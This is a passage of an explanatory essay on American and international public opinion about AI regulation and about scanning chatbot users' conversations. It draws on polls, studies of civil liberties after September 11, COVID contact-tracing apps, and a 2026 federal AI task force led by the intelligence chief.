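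The conjoint study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* gives better evidence on which trade-offs people would accept. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of hypothetical regulations, which varied at random in who wrote them, their purpose and their geographical scope.

The purpose of the rules mattered most. Across about 256,000 proposals, people chose about 56% of those aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at promoting innovation, a difference of 12 percentage points. Who wrote the rules and whether they were national or international each made a difference of only about 3 points.

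On average, people preferred governments to technology firms and international rules to national ones. Americans also preferred governments to firms but had no clear preference between international and national rules. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. Across the whole sample, people who trusted their government were no more likely than others to support AI regulation in general.

The identity of the enforcer may still matter a good deal. The study varied who developed the rules, not who would read the information collected under them. Respondents also couldn't choose independent experts, the most popular option in the American polls, and none of the proposals specified whether anyone would monitor users.

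When a question does mention people's data, answers depend a good deal on which agency would receive it. YouGov asked how often technology companies should share customers' data when each of four federal agencies requests it. The table shows the share who answered "always" or "usually".

| Agency asking for the data | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | 35% | 29% | 47% |
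| Drug Enforcement Administration | 30% | 23% | 42% |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | 27% | 16% | 46% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 25% | 25% | 34% |

The gap between the parties was 9 points for the disease agency and 30 points for the immigration agency. Nearly half of Democrats said companies should never share data with the immigration agency, compared with 9% of Republicans. The samples were small, at about 350 Democrats and 280 Republicans, so differences of a few points could be chance, but a 30-point gap is too large for that. No agency had majority support for routine sharing, even though catching criminals and stopping epidemics are popular goals.

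A bill on monitoring AI users could gain or lose much of its support depending on who receives the reports, even though most voters would never read the clause that specifies this. Having an independent board check flagged conversations before anything went to the police would fit the public's stated preferences better than sending reports directly to an agency. The objection to surveillance would remain, because board members would also be strangers reading private conversations.

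### Lessons from September 11 and COVID-19

Political scientists have studied similar trade-offs after a terrorist attack and during a pandemic. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), Darren Davis and Brian Silver analysed a national survey of 1,448 Americans from the months after the September 11 attacks. People who felt more threatened were more willing to give up civil liberties for security, but those who distrusted the federal government were less willing, however threatened they felt. Black Americans were much less willing than white or Latino Americans. Davis and Silver thought this might reflect Black Americans' long struggle for civil rights.

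The finding about trust probably applies to AI too. If a company scans chats for terrorists, users have to trust someone to delete everyone else's chats and not to extend the search to tax evasion or political protest. People who don't trust the government to keep those limits have a good reason to oppose the scanning, even if they take the danger seriously. In June 2026, 72% of YouGov's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that the government could use surveillance powers against political opponents or to suppress dissent.

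This could be consistent with the conjoint study, which found no link between trust in government and support for AI regulation, if trust matters far more for user-level measures than for developer-level ones. A person needs little trust to want the government to test a company's product, because the company would suffer most of the harm if officials abused their power, but she needs much more to let officials receive her own conversations. Neither study directly tested whether trust matters more for user-level measures.

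The sense of threat carries over less well to AI. In late 2001 Americans had just seen the September 11 attacks, and their trust in government had risen sharply. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and public confidence in the government's handling of AI is low. A catastrophe involving AI could change opinion quickly, and public support for monitoring might then peak when legislators had little time to write safeguards.

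Contact-tracing apps offer a more hopeful comparison for supporters of monitoring. During the COVID-19 pandemic, these apps used people's phones to warn them that they had been near an infected person. In *Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, Laszlo Horvath, Susan Banducci and Oliver James tested what made British people willing to install one. Participants in a conjoint experiment chose between apps with different privacy features. Before they chose, the researchers prompted a randomly selected group of them to think about data breaches.

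The prompt made no significant difference. Participants even preferred a centralised system run by the National Health Service to a decentralised one, although privacy experts generally favoured decentralised systems. The researchers suggest that trust in the health service eased people's worries about privacy. This is fairly direct evidence that people can still support a monitoring scheme after a privacy warning if they trust whoever runs it.

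AI monitoring would lack several of the app's advantages. People in Britain could decline to install the app or delete it later, but chatbot users couldn't switch off a legally required scan. The app also benefited its users directly by warning them about their own health. Scanning chats for terrorists protects the public as a whole, and the only personal result for a user might be a false accusation. Few chatbot companies or police forces are as well liked as the National Health Service.

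The contact-tracing apps also show that people don't always do what they tell pollsters they will. In a survey of about 6,000 people in five countries in spring 2020, large majorities said they would install one. The app for England and Wales later had regular users equal to about 28% of the population. This figure understates take-up among people who could have used the app, because the population includes children and people without a suitable phone, but it is still well below what the survey suggested. If a monitored chatbot put people off in the same way, some would switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company could look for attackers.

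### An intelligence chief takes charge of AI policy

Who enforces AI rules became a more pressing question on 4 October 2026, when President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Clayton will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He has called AI a "national security issue" and opposes pausing its development.

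The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff and coordinates federal work on AI so that the country keeps its lead. As Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out, it is not a conventional regulator. It must also produce a report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role. The announcement gave the force no power to read anyone's chats. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and Clayton once ran the agency that regulates the stock market. Both men's experience could be useful to a government that wanted to treat AI as an ordinary product.

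Yet Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* If the force proposed that companies report suspicious users, opponents could accurately say that the plan came from the head of American intelligence, without exaggerating how the monitoring worked. The same plan would be harder to attack if it came from a consumer agency.

Anthropic's dispute with the government has given people another reason to ask who would control the information. In 2025 Anthropic refused to let law enforcement use its models for certain surveillance tasks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025), an opinion piece by the co-chief executive of a company that sells AI governance tools, explains that language models make it much easier to search huge collections of data and guess who fits a profile. Records that officials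 would not have had time to read ten years ago may now be worth keeping.

By February 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, was issuing threats and ultimatums to Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. Morning Consult found that more than half of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those who had heard of it, 50% thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 35% thought it was necessary for national security.

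Republicans' answers to a Data for Progress survey show that surveillance troubles people who otherwise side with the government. They agreed, by 55% to 36%, that the government should be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations. But they disagreed, by 52% to 40%, when the purpose was analysing citizens' personal data.

The dispute bears on safety measures because a company that scans for dangerous users would accumulate flagged conversations, most of them from innocent people. The company might promise to send the police only the few that showed a real threat, but customers would have to believe it could keep that promise if a government department demanded the rest and threatened penalties. Many people seem to want companies to limit how the government uses their products, but want someone else to regulate the companies. In the Morning Consult poll,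 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government wants to use them differently. Only 21% of Navigator Research's respondents named AI companies among those they most trusted to regulate AI.

Clayton's force had 120 days to report, so its findings would be due around the start of February 2027. If it recommends that independent experts test new models, the polls suggest that most Americans will approve, including many who distrust the administration. Most Democrats and perhaps many Republicans would probably object to a recommendation that chatbot companies send suspicious conversations to an intelligence agency, and they may well include people who told pollsters they wanted more regulation.
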